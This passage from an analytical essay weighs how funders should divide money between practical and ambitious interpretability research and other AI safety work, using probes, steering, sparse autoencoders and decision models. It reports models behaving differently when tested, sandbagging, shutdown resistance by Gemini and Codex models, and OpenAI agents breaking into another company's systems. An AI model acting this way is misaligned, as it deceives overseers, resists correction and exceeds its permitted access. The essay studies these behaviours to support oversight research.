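The probe's usefulness depends on its error rates in real traffic, which may be much higher than on its training examples. In AISI's sandbagging game, for instance, an innocent model's double negatives set off the probes. The features that Anthropic tested on Sonnet 4.5 predicted misbehaviour only weakly, though they had not been trained for that purpose, as a probe would be. When a language model reviews every alarm, false alarms mostly waste computing time. Missed cases are worse because the reviewer never sees them, so a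 developer should also review a random sample of the exchanges that the probe did not flag.

### How much credit interpretability deserves

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own models. Outsiders can't repeat the steering of Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic doesn't release the weights, but they can test the method on other models. Tim Hua and his collaborators have trained models to act differently when being evaluated, which lets researchers check whether steering reveals behaviour they already know is there.

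Companies also have more reason to publish a discovery than an analysis that found nothing. Suppose a hypothetical company runs 20 white-box investigations and writes about only the four that found something. Readers would see the four successes but not the 16 failures. Anthropic has been more open than that. It published the steering experiment that had no effect on financial crimes, and it called its features' predictions quite weak. But nobody outside the company knows how many investigations it didn't report.

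Many of these results came from simple tools. Steering with contrasting prompts requires little more than subtracting the model's activations on one sentence from its activations on another, and a developer can train a probe without understanding the rest of the network. Sparse autoencoders also contributed in the Sonnet 4.5 case by showing which concepts had grown stronger during training. When Anthropic steered the model during automated audits, one of the two directions with the broadest effects was a sparse autoencoder feature. None of these results required anything close to a full explanation of the model.

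Supporters can reply that finding one broken test could be worth years of salaries, because a company that relies on the test may misjudge every model in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an interpretability team costs $10 million a year and has a 20% chance each year of finding a serious fault in the company's tests. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that no other method would have found the fault in time, and a 50% chance that the company acts on it. If acting prevents $200 million of harm on average, the team is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $200 million, or $10 million a year, which just covers its cost. If acting prevents $2 billion of harm, the team is worth ten times its cost.

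In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the argument is weakest on whether other methods would have missed the fault, because the model had mentioned testing in most of the scenarios. This part of the argument gets stronger as models write down less of their reasoning. Whether the company acts depends more on its executives than on the researchers. The executives could make action more likely by stating before the next audit which findings would delay a release.

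## Should the money go to full understanding or to practical tools?

Anthropic showed that test awareness had distorted Sonnet 4.5's results, even though it was far from having a full explanation of the model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team drew a general lesson from cases like this. After years of seeking full explanations, it announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would use the simplest methods that make progress on safety problems. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of full understanding the same month. A funder who supports interpretability has to divide the money between these two programmes.

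### DeepMind's case for practical tools

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that researchers can easily spend months on work that feels like progress but isn't. To avoid this, the team ties each project to a "North Star", an intermediate goal that matters for safety, and to a proxy task, which researchers can measure on today's models. For example, the goal might be to stop future models from acting differently when tested. Nobody can experiment on those models yet, so the proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it. A proxy task is good enough if success at it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal.

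Researchers should then try the easiest methods first, such as rewriting the prompt, reading the chain of thought, steering or training a probe. They should invent something new only when these fail. The team's study of shutdown resistance followed this rule. White-box methods would have taken a lot of resources to use on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they turned out to be unnecessary.

The team also lets researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, which it tries to keep to two weeks. They then look for a task that would show their insight is real. Correctly predicting what some intervention will do counts as such a task. If they can't find one, they should move on or extend the period, at most once. The team advises against exploring in tiny models, whose quirks may not carry over to leading models.

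Proxy tasks can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts like "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives more carefully.

The team changed course mainly because models now do things worth explaining, such as recognising when they are being tested, which earlier models rarely did, and because it was disappointed by how little progress anyone had made towards full reverse-engineering. Modern agents also act over long conversations and use many tools, which makes their behaviour harder to trace. The team still wants ambitious work to continue as one of several approaches, but thinks an additional researcher would probably do more good by working on a proxy task.

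The best example of this method, the steering of Sonnet 4.5, doesn't fit it perfectly. The Anthropic group that did the work, led by Jack Lindsey, usually picks a strange behaviour and follows its curiosity until it understands what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful before then. DeepMind's team calls his group unusually successful and thinks it can relax the method's safeguards, but expects that most researchers can't. A funder who accepts this has to work out which applicants can.

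### What the team learned from sparse autoencoders

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell how much that mattered. Perfect rebuilding seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error an autoencoder could have and still be useful for, say, catching a deceptive model. The team says it learned little in the first six months about whether the technique would work.

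The team learned more by testing the autoencoders on a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used them to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. An ordinary probe can use every number in an activation, so it may rely on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The researchers expected a probe that used only a few meaningful features to make this mistake less often, and therefore to work better on unfamiliar requests.

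The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, and some harmless ones contained alarming text with an innocent instruction, such as to count its words. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The ordinary probe scored 0.999 on these prompts, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

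A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features could, and it did well on new prompts of the same kind. But it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the researchers had predicted it would do better. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt, the probe's score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. A developer who checked only familiar prompts would hardly have noticed the drop.

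The comparison was somewhat unfair to the autoencoders. They helped the researchers notice that all the questions in the training data were harmless, and correcting this flaw improved the ordinary probe too. A score of 0.999 also left little room for improvement. But other tests were also discouraging. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well. In their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that probes built on autoencoders didn't consistently beat simpler ones even in difficult conditions. DeepMind's team mentions one study in which autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information, though they were outperformed when all the text was in English.

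Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably invested too much in autoencoders, though they still value them for finding things nobody thought to look for. These results are a good reason to stop funding work that only improves reconstruction scores. They are weaker evidence against pursuing full understanding, because autoencoders are only one approach to it.

### Can anyone measure progress towards full understanding?

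Gao agrees that a field needs good feedback, and in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* he claims that ambitious research has it. Researchers can test an explanation of a feature by replacing the feature's real values with those the explanation predicts. If the explanation is right, the model should work as well as before. They can test a circuit with causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap won't affect the model's behaviour. If the behaviour does change, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

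Gao concedes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone has devised. Researchers therefore have to use weaker tests and make them stricter as methods improve. This doesn't worry him much, because AI capabilities have advanced quickly even though nobody can define general intelligence precisely. He is more concerned that a result under a stricter test may look no more impressive than an old result under a weaker one, which gives researchers little reason to publish it. He wants the field to value rigour more.

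If every method scores zero, a funder can't tell whether full understanding is five years away or fifty. The weaker tests can rank methods, but so could the rebuilding scores, from which DeepMind's team learned little. Better scores justify more funding only if they correlate with something else people value, such as correct predictions about when a model will fail. Gao's experiments provide some evidence of this.

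### Circuits small enough to read

In an ordinary network, nearly every neuron connects to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models without most of these connections by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections is less able to share one concept with many other neurons, so its function should be easier to identify.

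The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the error below a fixed limit. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only a task's circuit, the model did badly on that task.

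One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, selects the single or double quotation mark that ends a piece of text. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another neuron's output is positive if that mark is double and negative if it is single. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

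Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the text so far, and checks whether the average is high enough to suggest a nested list. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did start to close long nested lists incorrectly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers also caused the sparse model to close a simple list incorrectly by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it.

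DeepMind's team accepts this kind of trick as a test of understanding, so the experiment meets one of the team's two main demands. It doesn't meet the other, because closing brackets has no obvious link to a safety goal.

The results also come from favourable conditions. For close study, the researchers chose three tasks that looked simple, and each circuit took them about a day to analyse. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so a model that would normally need $10 million of computing to train would need $1 billion to $10 billion. The researchers also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to explain a leading model fully this way, and acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply.

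They suggest two ways round the cost. One is to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, released in 2020, and look for patterns that might recur in larger models. The other is to train a sparse model to imitate an existing model on one narrow subject, such as deception. In an early trial, they changed the signal for a quotation mark in a sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model paired with it, which became much more likely to write the other kind of quotation mark. If this worked for deception, a pragmatic researcher would have good reason to use it.

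### What 2026 added

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work from circuits to single weights. It reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones. Interpreting single weights matters because a weight that helps with one task may also serve many others, and someone who has explained it only for the first task hasn't fully understood it. However, this result doesn't reduce the cost of sparse models.

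Gurnee and colleagues took a different route in July, when they studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asks whether a model has something like the small set of thoughts that a person can put into words, as distinct from all the processing a person never notices. They built a tool called the Jacobian lens to look for it. For each layer, the tool measures how a small change in the activations there would affect the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones, and averages the answer over 1,000 prompts:

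*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(this layer)

Multiplying an activation by *J* and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates a general readiness to write about something from what the model happens to be writing in one text.

When the model read code with a bug, for example, the lens showed that it had detected the bug. When the researchers suppressed all such representations, the model could still write fluently but did worse at more complicated reasoning. The lens also has safety uses. It picked up words like "fake" and "fictional" during some alignment tests, and removing those representations sometimes exposed malicious behaviour. In a model trained to write malicious code, it picked up "secretly" and "trick".

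The theory then led to a new way to train models. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, changing what it would say if interrupted should change how it thinks. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever it was interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the new representations.

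This is good evidence for the value of the curiosity-driven research that Ngo and others defend, since a question borrowed from neuroscience led to a practical method. It is much weaker evidence that anyone will fully understand a leading model. The lens finds only concepts that fit in a single word or word fragment, its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network, and the representations it reads are a small part of what the model does. The lens is also a refinement of the logit lens, which gave investigators no reliable benefit in Pando, so it needs a similar comparison with simpler methods.

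### Is full understanding attainable?

The commenter on Gao's essay who worried about hidden structure thinks people can't fully understand a model, because it contains more detail about the world than anyone can hold in mind. Supporters could settle for good approximate explanations, but the commenter doubts that research with that goal should still be called "ambitious."

Nanda has reached a similar view. Wiblin says in the introduction to their interview that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. Nanda's team is willing to leave a network's messier rules unexplained and see how much it can do with the tidier ones.

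Gao acknowledges that full understanding might not be possible, but argues that the benefits would be large enough to justify the risk. Potts is reluctant to dismiss any line of research, because he has lived through several major shifts in his field and worries about steering people away from topics that turn out to matter. Their case is stronger because a programme that fails to explain everything can still produce useful methods. The commenter who called the goal unattainable likes most of the ambitious projects and wants them in the portfolio.

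### Breakthroughs without a plan

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to how DeepMind's team chooses its projects. He thinks the most important breakthroughs almost never come with a plan for how they will help. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the effects of their theories, especially before developing them, and they would have done worse if they had considered only ideas likely to be useful within ten years. Ngo expects that constant attention to impact steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind great science. He later clarified that his harshest criticism was for other parts of AI safety.

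*Scientific Promise* (2026), a survey of the philosophy of science, describes the underlying problem that scientists can't judge how well a theory performs until somebody has worked on it. Demanding evidence before the work begins could therefore stop people from developing new theories. The survey's example is the sixteenth-century dispute over whether to pursue Copernicus's astronomy or Ptolemy's.

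This problem makes it as hard to choose among curious researchers as to reject them. Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, but a funder would also need to know how many equally curious people found nothing. One person who replied to Ngo thought the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI research that created the danger.

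DeepMind's team admits that Ngo may be right about where the greatest insights come from, and its members disagree about how much undirected work to support. They want some researchers to do undirected work, but they think researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, so an additional researcher should usually choose more directed work.

The dispute partly depends on how often a two-week check would end a project that was going to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs 1 and has a 5% chance of paying 100, for a net value of 5 − 1 = 4. Suppose also that a check after the first fifth of the work identifies half of the projects that will fail. If the check never rejects a future success, the net value rises to 4.38, because the funder stops paying for those failures early. If it also rejects half of the future successes, the value falls to 1.9. In this example,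 the check is worth having only if it rejects fewer than about 8% of future successes. Ngo's examples suggest the real figure could be much higher, but nobody has measured it.

### Does use-inspired research resolve the dispute?

Governments face a similar choice when they divide money between basic science and applied research. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the political scientist Donald Stokes argued that a project can aim at both understanding and use. *Translation Readiness Index* (2026) lists his three categories as pure basic, pure applied and use-inspired basic research. Louis Pasteur is the model for use-inspired basic research because he studied how microbes live while trying to solve practical problems such as spoiled wine.

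A position paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, applies this idea to the interpretability dispute. *Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety* recommends that researchers start from practical problems but try to understand them deeply. Ideally, their solutions would then generalise, and they would know where those solutions stop working. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* makes a similar proposal for AI safety in general.

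The proposal's advice sometimes differs from DeepMind's. DeepMind's team moved on once it found a prompt that stopped Gemini from resisting shutdown. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the same instruction, and DeepMind's team could only guess why. A researcher who followed Stokes would have gone on to study why the wording worked and which models it might fail on. That would have taken longer, but the result might have been more useful.

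For a funder, though, the proposal mostly renames the dispute. Gao could call his work use-inspired, since he wants to detect scheming and find out why safety methods work. DeepMind's team could also call its exploratory projects use-inspired. They disagree about how long researchers should work without a practical result, and Stokes's categories don't set a limit. For example, whether sparse circuits for quotation marks count as use-inspired or pure basic research depends on whether a use ten years away qualifies.

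Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a stricter standard, judging interpretability by how far its insights lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. This would help a funder assess finished work. For unfinished work it faces Ngo's objection again, because nobody knows yet which decisions the insights will affect.

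### Which project to try first

Barez and colleagues describe the division of resources between these programmes as an open problem that isn't technical. Economists have solved a simple version of it. In 1979, Martin Weitzman considered someone who can try several uncertain projects one after another, pays a cost for each, and in the end keeps only the best result. He showed that the best order depends on each project's reservation value *z*, which is the result someone would need to have already for the project to be only just worth trying. If a project costs *c* and pays an uncertain amount *X*, then *z* satisfies

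*c* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average improvement on *z*. Weitzman's rule is to try the project with the highest *z* first, and to stop once the best result so far is higher than the *z* of every untried project.

Suppose a practical project and an ambitious one each cost 1. The practical project certainly pays 5, and the ambitious one has a 5% chance of paying 100 and otherwise pays nothing. (These numbers are invented.) Both have an average net value of 4. But their reservation values are very different:

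Practical: 1 = 5 − *z*, so *z* = 4

Ambitious: 1 = 0.05 × (100 − *z*), so *z* = 80

| Starting with | Net value if there is time for one | Net value if there is time for both |
|---|---|---|
| The practical project | 4 | 7.75 |
| The ambitious project | 4 | 7.80 |

If there is time for both projects, the ambitious one should come first. If it succeeds, the funder can skip the practical one and save 1, and if it fails, the practical one is still available. If there is time for only one, the two are equally good choices. The ambitious project succeeds only 5% of the time, so the right order saves very little and matters far less than having time for both.

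Ambitious research also needs a higher chance of success when time is short. If there is time for only one project, the ambitious one needs at least a 5% chance of success to match the practical one. If there is time for both, the ambitious one should come first if its chance is above about 1.04%. Two funders who agree that the chance is 2% could therefore make opposite choices if only one of them expects to have time for both projects.

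Ambitious projects usually take longer, which Weitzman's example ignores. Suppose the practical project takes two years and the ambitious one takes six. One team does them in turn, and a result is useful only if it arrives before a very powerful AI system does. Let *T* be the number of years until then. If the team goes on to the second project whenever it still has a use for it and time remains, then starting with the practical project is better by

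4 · P(*T* ≥ 2) − 4.05 · P(*T* ≥ 6)

Someone with short timelines might put these chances at 80% and 30%, which gives the practical project an advantage of about 2. Someone with long timelines might put them at 100% and 95%, which shrinks the advantage to about 0.15. The ambitious project wins only for someone who is almost certain they have six years. So a team can have good reason to do the practical project first even if it expects powerful AI to arrive late.

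DeepMind's team holds a similar view for a different reason. It gives substantial weight to powerful AI arriving within two to five years and particularly values work that would be useful by then. But it would want frequent feedback even if powerful AI were 20 years away, because it believes feedback lets research progress faster for the same effort. Gao says ambitious research has such feedback too, so longer timelines alone wouldn't end their disagreement.

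A field can work on both projects at once, however. If one team is already doing the practical project, a funder can pay a second team to start the ambitious one now. In the example, that adds 4.75 · P(*T* ≥ 6) − 1, which is positive if the chance of having six years is more than about 21%. The person with short timelines, who puts that chance at 30%, should still fund both teams. Someone who puts it at 10% should fund only the practical one, unless AI systems can do enough of the ambitious work to finish it sooner.

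## How does interpretability rank against other safety investments?

Funders have to decide how much money interpretability as a whole should get compared with red-teaming, AI control and other safety work. Hardly anyone has published an estimate of what the next dollar would achieve in each. Funders can look instead at where researchers work, what experts recommend, and what governments, charities and AI companies fund. Most of this evidence shows only that people consider interpretability worth some investment.

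### Where safety researchers work

The most detailed staffing figures come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which estimates how many people work full-time on each line of research.

| Line of research | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting models by optimising their outputs) | Over 500 |
| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 |
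| Safeguards, such as filters for harmful requests | Over 100 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar tools | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Monitoring the chain of thought | 10–100 |
| AI control | 5–50 |

These are rough guesses. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and say they aren't specialists in almost any of the topics. Coefficient Giving, the charity formerly known as Open Philanthropy, paid for the work and also funds many of the lines of research it covers.

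The review's 14 entries under interpretability add up to between 384 and 934 people, but this total counts some people more than once. Two entries, pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability", list the same ten names as examples. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked in all of technical AI safety, and found interpretability among the three largest categories. One reader thought the analysis had missed dozens of organisations.

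Counting papers would give a different result. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, lists 34 papers on testing models' capabilities. The review itself lists 44 outputs on sparse autoencoders and similar tools and 6 on safeguards. At least as many people probably work on safeguards as on sparse autoencoders, but much of the safeguards work happens inside companies that have little reason to publish it.

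Staff numbers can help rank fields if progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, *n*, as in the earlier illustration. One more researcher adds about *k*/*n*, where *k* measures how promising the field is. That researcher would do as much good in reverse engineering as in AI control if reverse engineering were more promising by the ratio of the two fields' staff numbers. Using Arb Research's ranges, this ratio could be anywhere from 2 (100 people in reverse engineering and 50 in control) to 40 (200 and 5). So someone who is sure that reverse engineering is ten times as promising still can't tell from these figures where the next researcher should go.

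The figures also don't show that anyone compared the options before choosing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks researchers do too much undirected work because they enjoy it. Many of the people in iterative alignment would have those jobs anyway, because companies' customers want models that follow instructions.

More interpretability research does not have to mean less of other safety work. According to the review, safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, so such a company could double its interpretability team without moving anyone from red-teaming.

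### What governments, charities and experts recommend

Official documents usually list interpretability alongside other safety research without ranking it. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommends a research programme on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attacks, led by the defence research agency DARPA, but doesn't specify how to divide the money among them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sorts research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring them after deployment, but doesn't rank these categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence on risks and safeguards and deliberately makes no policy recommendations.

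Calls for proposals offer money, but they too are lists of research areas. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research in 21 areas, several of which were kinds of interpretability. In July 2025, AISI opened its Alignment Project with more than £15 million for subjects ranging from interpretability to game theory and cognitive science. The amount a funder awards to each area would be better evidence of its priorities, though it also depends on who applies.

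O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues came closer to a ranking in *Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities* (2025). They asked 53 specialists about the importance and tractability of 105 research areas. Several of the highest-scoring areas involved testing models, for example for deception or knowledge of dangerous weapons. This is some evidence for putting testing first, but importance and tractability don't account for how much others already spend. The specialists also answered before models' reasoning became much harder to monitor in 2026, which might have changed their answers.

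### What OpenAI pays for

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's decisions afterwards show more about its priorities because they took time and money. In September, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear power stations.

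According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI's guidelines rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. They call for cleaner training data, stronger sandboxes, records that agents can't alter, and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before training has to stop. Interpretability isn't one of the three, but OpenAI's probes contribute to monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the whole monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. That figure includes the automated review of suspicious cases, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI spends on white-box monitoring.

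By November, OpenAI was using safety cases itself. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls after deployment. This is in effect a ranking for one company at one stage of development, and it reflects which methods work now. A funder choosing research that will take years needs to know which methods could work later.

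In November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four organisations that will assess its models from within the company. Three of them, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, will look mainly at how models behave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors would catch problems. The fourth, Goodfire, sells interpretability tools. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan for Goodfire's researchers to analyse the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own staff. He welcomes the extra help but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls the details of Goodfire's assessment the vaguest of the four.

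OpenAI had considered a much larger purchase, acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report, adds that the price would have been more than four times Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation in February. No deal followed, because Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers.

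If the report is right, an executive at OpenAI thought interpretability might be worth billions of dollars. But a company's price also reflects its staff, its future sales and how much its methods could improve products. A charity that wants to reduce risk should discount most of that value, especially since companies seem willing to pay for such applied work themselves.

### Hendrycks's case for spending less

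Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises Elon Musk's xAI, wants the field of mechanistic interpretability to shrink. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that researchers who try to reverse-engineer networks work at the wrong level of description. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the effects of single neurons. Large networks also have a huge number of weakly connected parts, so Hendrycks expects their important properties to appear only at a higher level.

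Hendrycks supports this with an argument about compression. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and he thinks a person could only work with an explanation of about a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. That is roughly a billion times smaller. He suspects that if an explanation that short could account for the model's abilities, nobody would have needed such a large model. A shorter explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

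He then reviews the field's record. In 2015, researchers began to produce images showing what single neurons in image classifiers respond to, but many neurons responded to several unrelated things. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that seem to determine a classifier's answer. In 2020, a paper reported that the maps barely changed when researchers randomized some of the network's layers, so the maps can't have depended much on what the network had learned. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different collection of sentences. DeepMind spent months studying how its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla does one task, but the parts it identified explained the behaviour less well when the task's format changed slightly. Researchers were later disappointed with sparse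 autoencoders too.

Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on reverse engineering models "roughly nonexistent" and conclude that funders should scale it down and plan for it to fail, though they don't want everyone to stop. They prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. This is also a white-box method, so Hendrycks ranks interpretability in the broad sense considerably higher than reverse engineering, which he ranks low.

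### The best answer to Hendrycks

The compression argument assumes that one person has to hold the whole explanation in mind. But programmers maintain software that nobody has read in full, because they can look up the part relevant to their question. An enormous explanation of a network could still be useful if a developer could search it.

Hendrycks's point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a developer may not know which part to look up. But the point applies at least as strongly to the methods he prefers. A single direction for honesty leaves out nearly everything about how a model decides whether to lie, so the developer still has to test whether changing that direction works in unusual cases.

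A detailed explanation can also reveal unusual cases where a model fails. Gao and colleagues worked out how a small model counts brackets, which let them predict that it would fail on long nested lists. A tester might have needed many attempts to find that failure. The model was tiny and the failure harmless, so this shows only that the method can work.

Results since 2025 are mixed. Prompting beat white-box tools in AuditBench, and three interpretability tools did not improve Claude Opus 4.8's predictions about Gemma. Both results support Hendrycks's view. But relevance patching was the most accurate tool in Pando when models gave false explanations of themselves, and Arb Research lists that method under reverse engineering because its inventors used it to find circuits.

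A funder can't decide how much to spend on reverse engineering from a poor record alone, because the benefit would probably come late and all at once. In most years, a programme with a 5% chance of a very large success will look as unsuccessful as one with no chance. Hendrycks's evidence should still lower a funder's estimate of that chance. Whether the drop is enough to justify spending less depends on how much time is left and whether simpler methods will keep working, and people disagree about both.

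### Ranking when people dispute the probabilities

A funder can still make progress by writing the disagreement down. Powerful AI could arrive soon or much later, and its behaviour could be either open, so that its answers and reasoning reveal what it is likely to do, or concealed. The table gives invented scores for how much good the next million dollars would do in each of these four futures.

| Investment | Short, open | Short, concealed | Long, open | Long, concealed |
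|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental interpretability | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Black-box testing | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Half each | 2.5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Fundamental interpretability research ranks low when time is short, because it won't be finished, and highest when there is time to finish it and no easier method works. Black-box testing is ready now, so its rank drops only if models hide problems from the tests.

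A funder can then average each investment's scores, weighting each future by its probability. Someone who distrusts all such probabilities can instead look at regret, the best available score in a future minus the investment's score. In the long, concealed future, for example, the regret for choosing testing is 9 − 1 = 8.

| Investment | Average with equal odds | Average with odds of 40, 30, 20 and 10% | Largest regret |
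|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental interpretability | 3.25 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Black-box testing | 3.0 | 3.4 | 8 |
| Half each | 3.125 | 2.6 | 4 |

The odds in the third column run in the same order as the futures in the first table, so they favour short timelines and open behaviour. Two people who agree on every score can therefore rank the investments in opposite ways. Interpretability leads whenever

8 · P(long, concealed) > 5 · P(short, open) + 2 · P(long, open)

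Both investments score 1 in the short, concealed future, so it doesn't affect their ranking. If timing and concealment are independent, someone who sees a 30% chance of a long time should put interpretability first only if they think concealment is more than 63% likely. At a 50% chance of a long time, the threshold for concealment is 47%, and at 80% it is 29%. So a person with short timelines can still favour interpretability, but only if they are fairly sure that models will hide what they are doing.

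### Which results survive a change of numbers?

Interpretability's lead under equal odds is fragile, since lowering its score in the long, concealed future from 9 to 8 would produce a tie. Someone persuaded by Hendrycks might cut that score to 3, which would lower interpretability's average to 1.75. Testing's lead under the other odds is much more secure, since interpretability's score in the long, concealed future would have to rise above 25 to overturn it.

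The case for dividing the money is even more robust, though not necessarily for dividing it evenly. If each investment is best in some future, and half the money does half the good, then some division always has a lower maximum regret than putting everything into either one. With these scores, maximum regret is lowest, at about 3.1, when 62% of the money goes to interpretability. If interpretability scored more than 11 in the long, concealed future, an even split would have a higher maximum regret than spending everything on interpretability.

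Regret also leaves out how likely each future is. A funder who thought the long, concealed future had a 1% chance would get the same advice to spend 62% on interpretability, which seems too much for such an unlikely case. A funder who has any confidence in the probabilities should give the averages more weight.

Adding a third option can also change the advice. Neither testing nor interpretability does much good in the short, concealed future, which has a 30% chance under the second set of odds. AI control seems better suited to that future because it restricts what a model can do even if nobody knows the model's goals. Suppose control scores 2, 6, 2 and 2. Under the second set of odds it averages 3.2, almost as much as testing and far more than interpretability. The even split between testing and interpretability now has a regret of 5 in the short, concealed future, so its largest regret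 is no smaller than interpretability's.

In the original table, a funder gains more from learning whether behaviour will be open or concealed than from learning whether the time will be short or long. With equal odds, a funder who knew for certain about concealment and invested accordingly would average 5.0 instead of 3.25, while one who knew only about timing would average 4.5. With the second set of odds, knowing about concealment adds 0.8 and knowing about timing adds 0.4. Once the funder knows about concealment, knowing about timing adds nothing, because testing is best in both open futures and interpretability is at least as good as testing in both concealed ones.

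That last result holds for any scores with the same order. It supports measuring how well people can monitor new models, as AISI and OpenAI do, whichever investment a funder currently prefers. The measurements from 2026 should already have made people think the concealed futures more likely. It is unclear how much more likely, because most of the measurements come from experiments in which researchers told models to hide something.

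### Will AI do the research soon?

The scores assume that fundamental interpretability takes a long time, which may stop being true if AI research is automated. Arb Research collected the dates by which the leaders of large AI companies expected to automate AI research fully. One company gave mid-2027, another March 2028, and a third a range from 2028 to 2035. These leaders have an interest in sounding close to success, but a funder with a ten-year programme can't ignore their forecasts.

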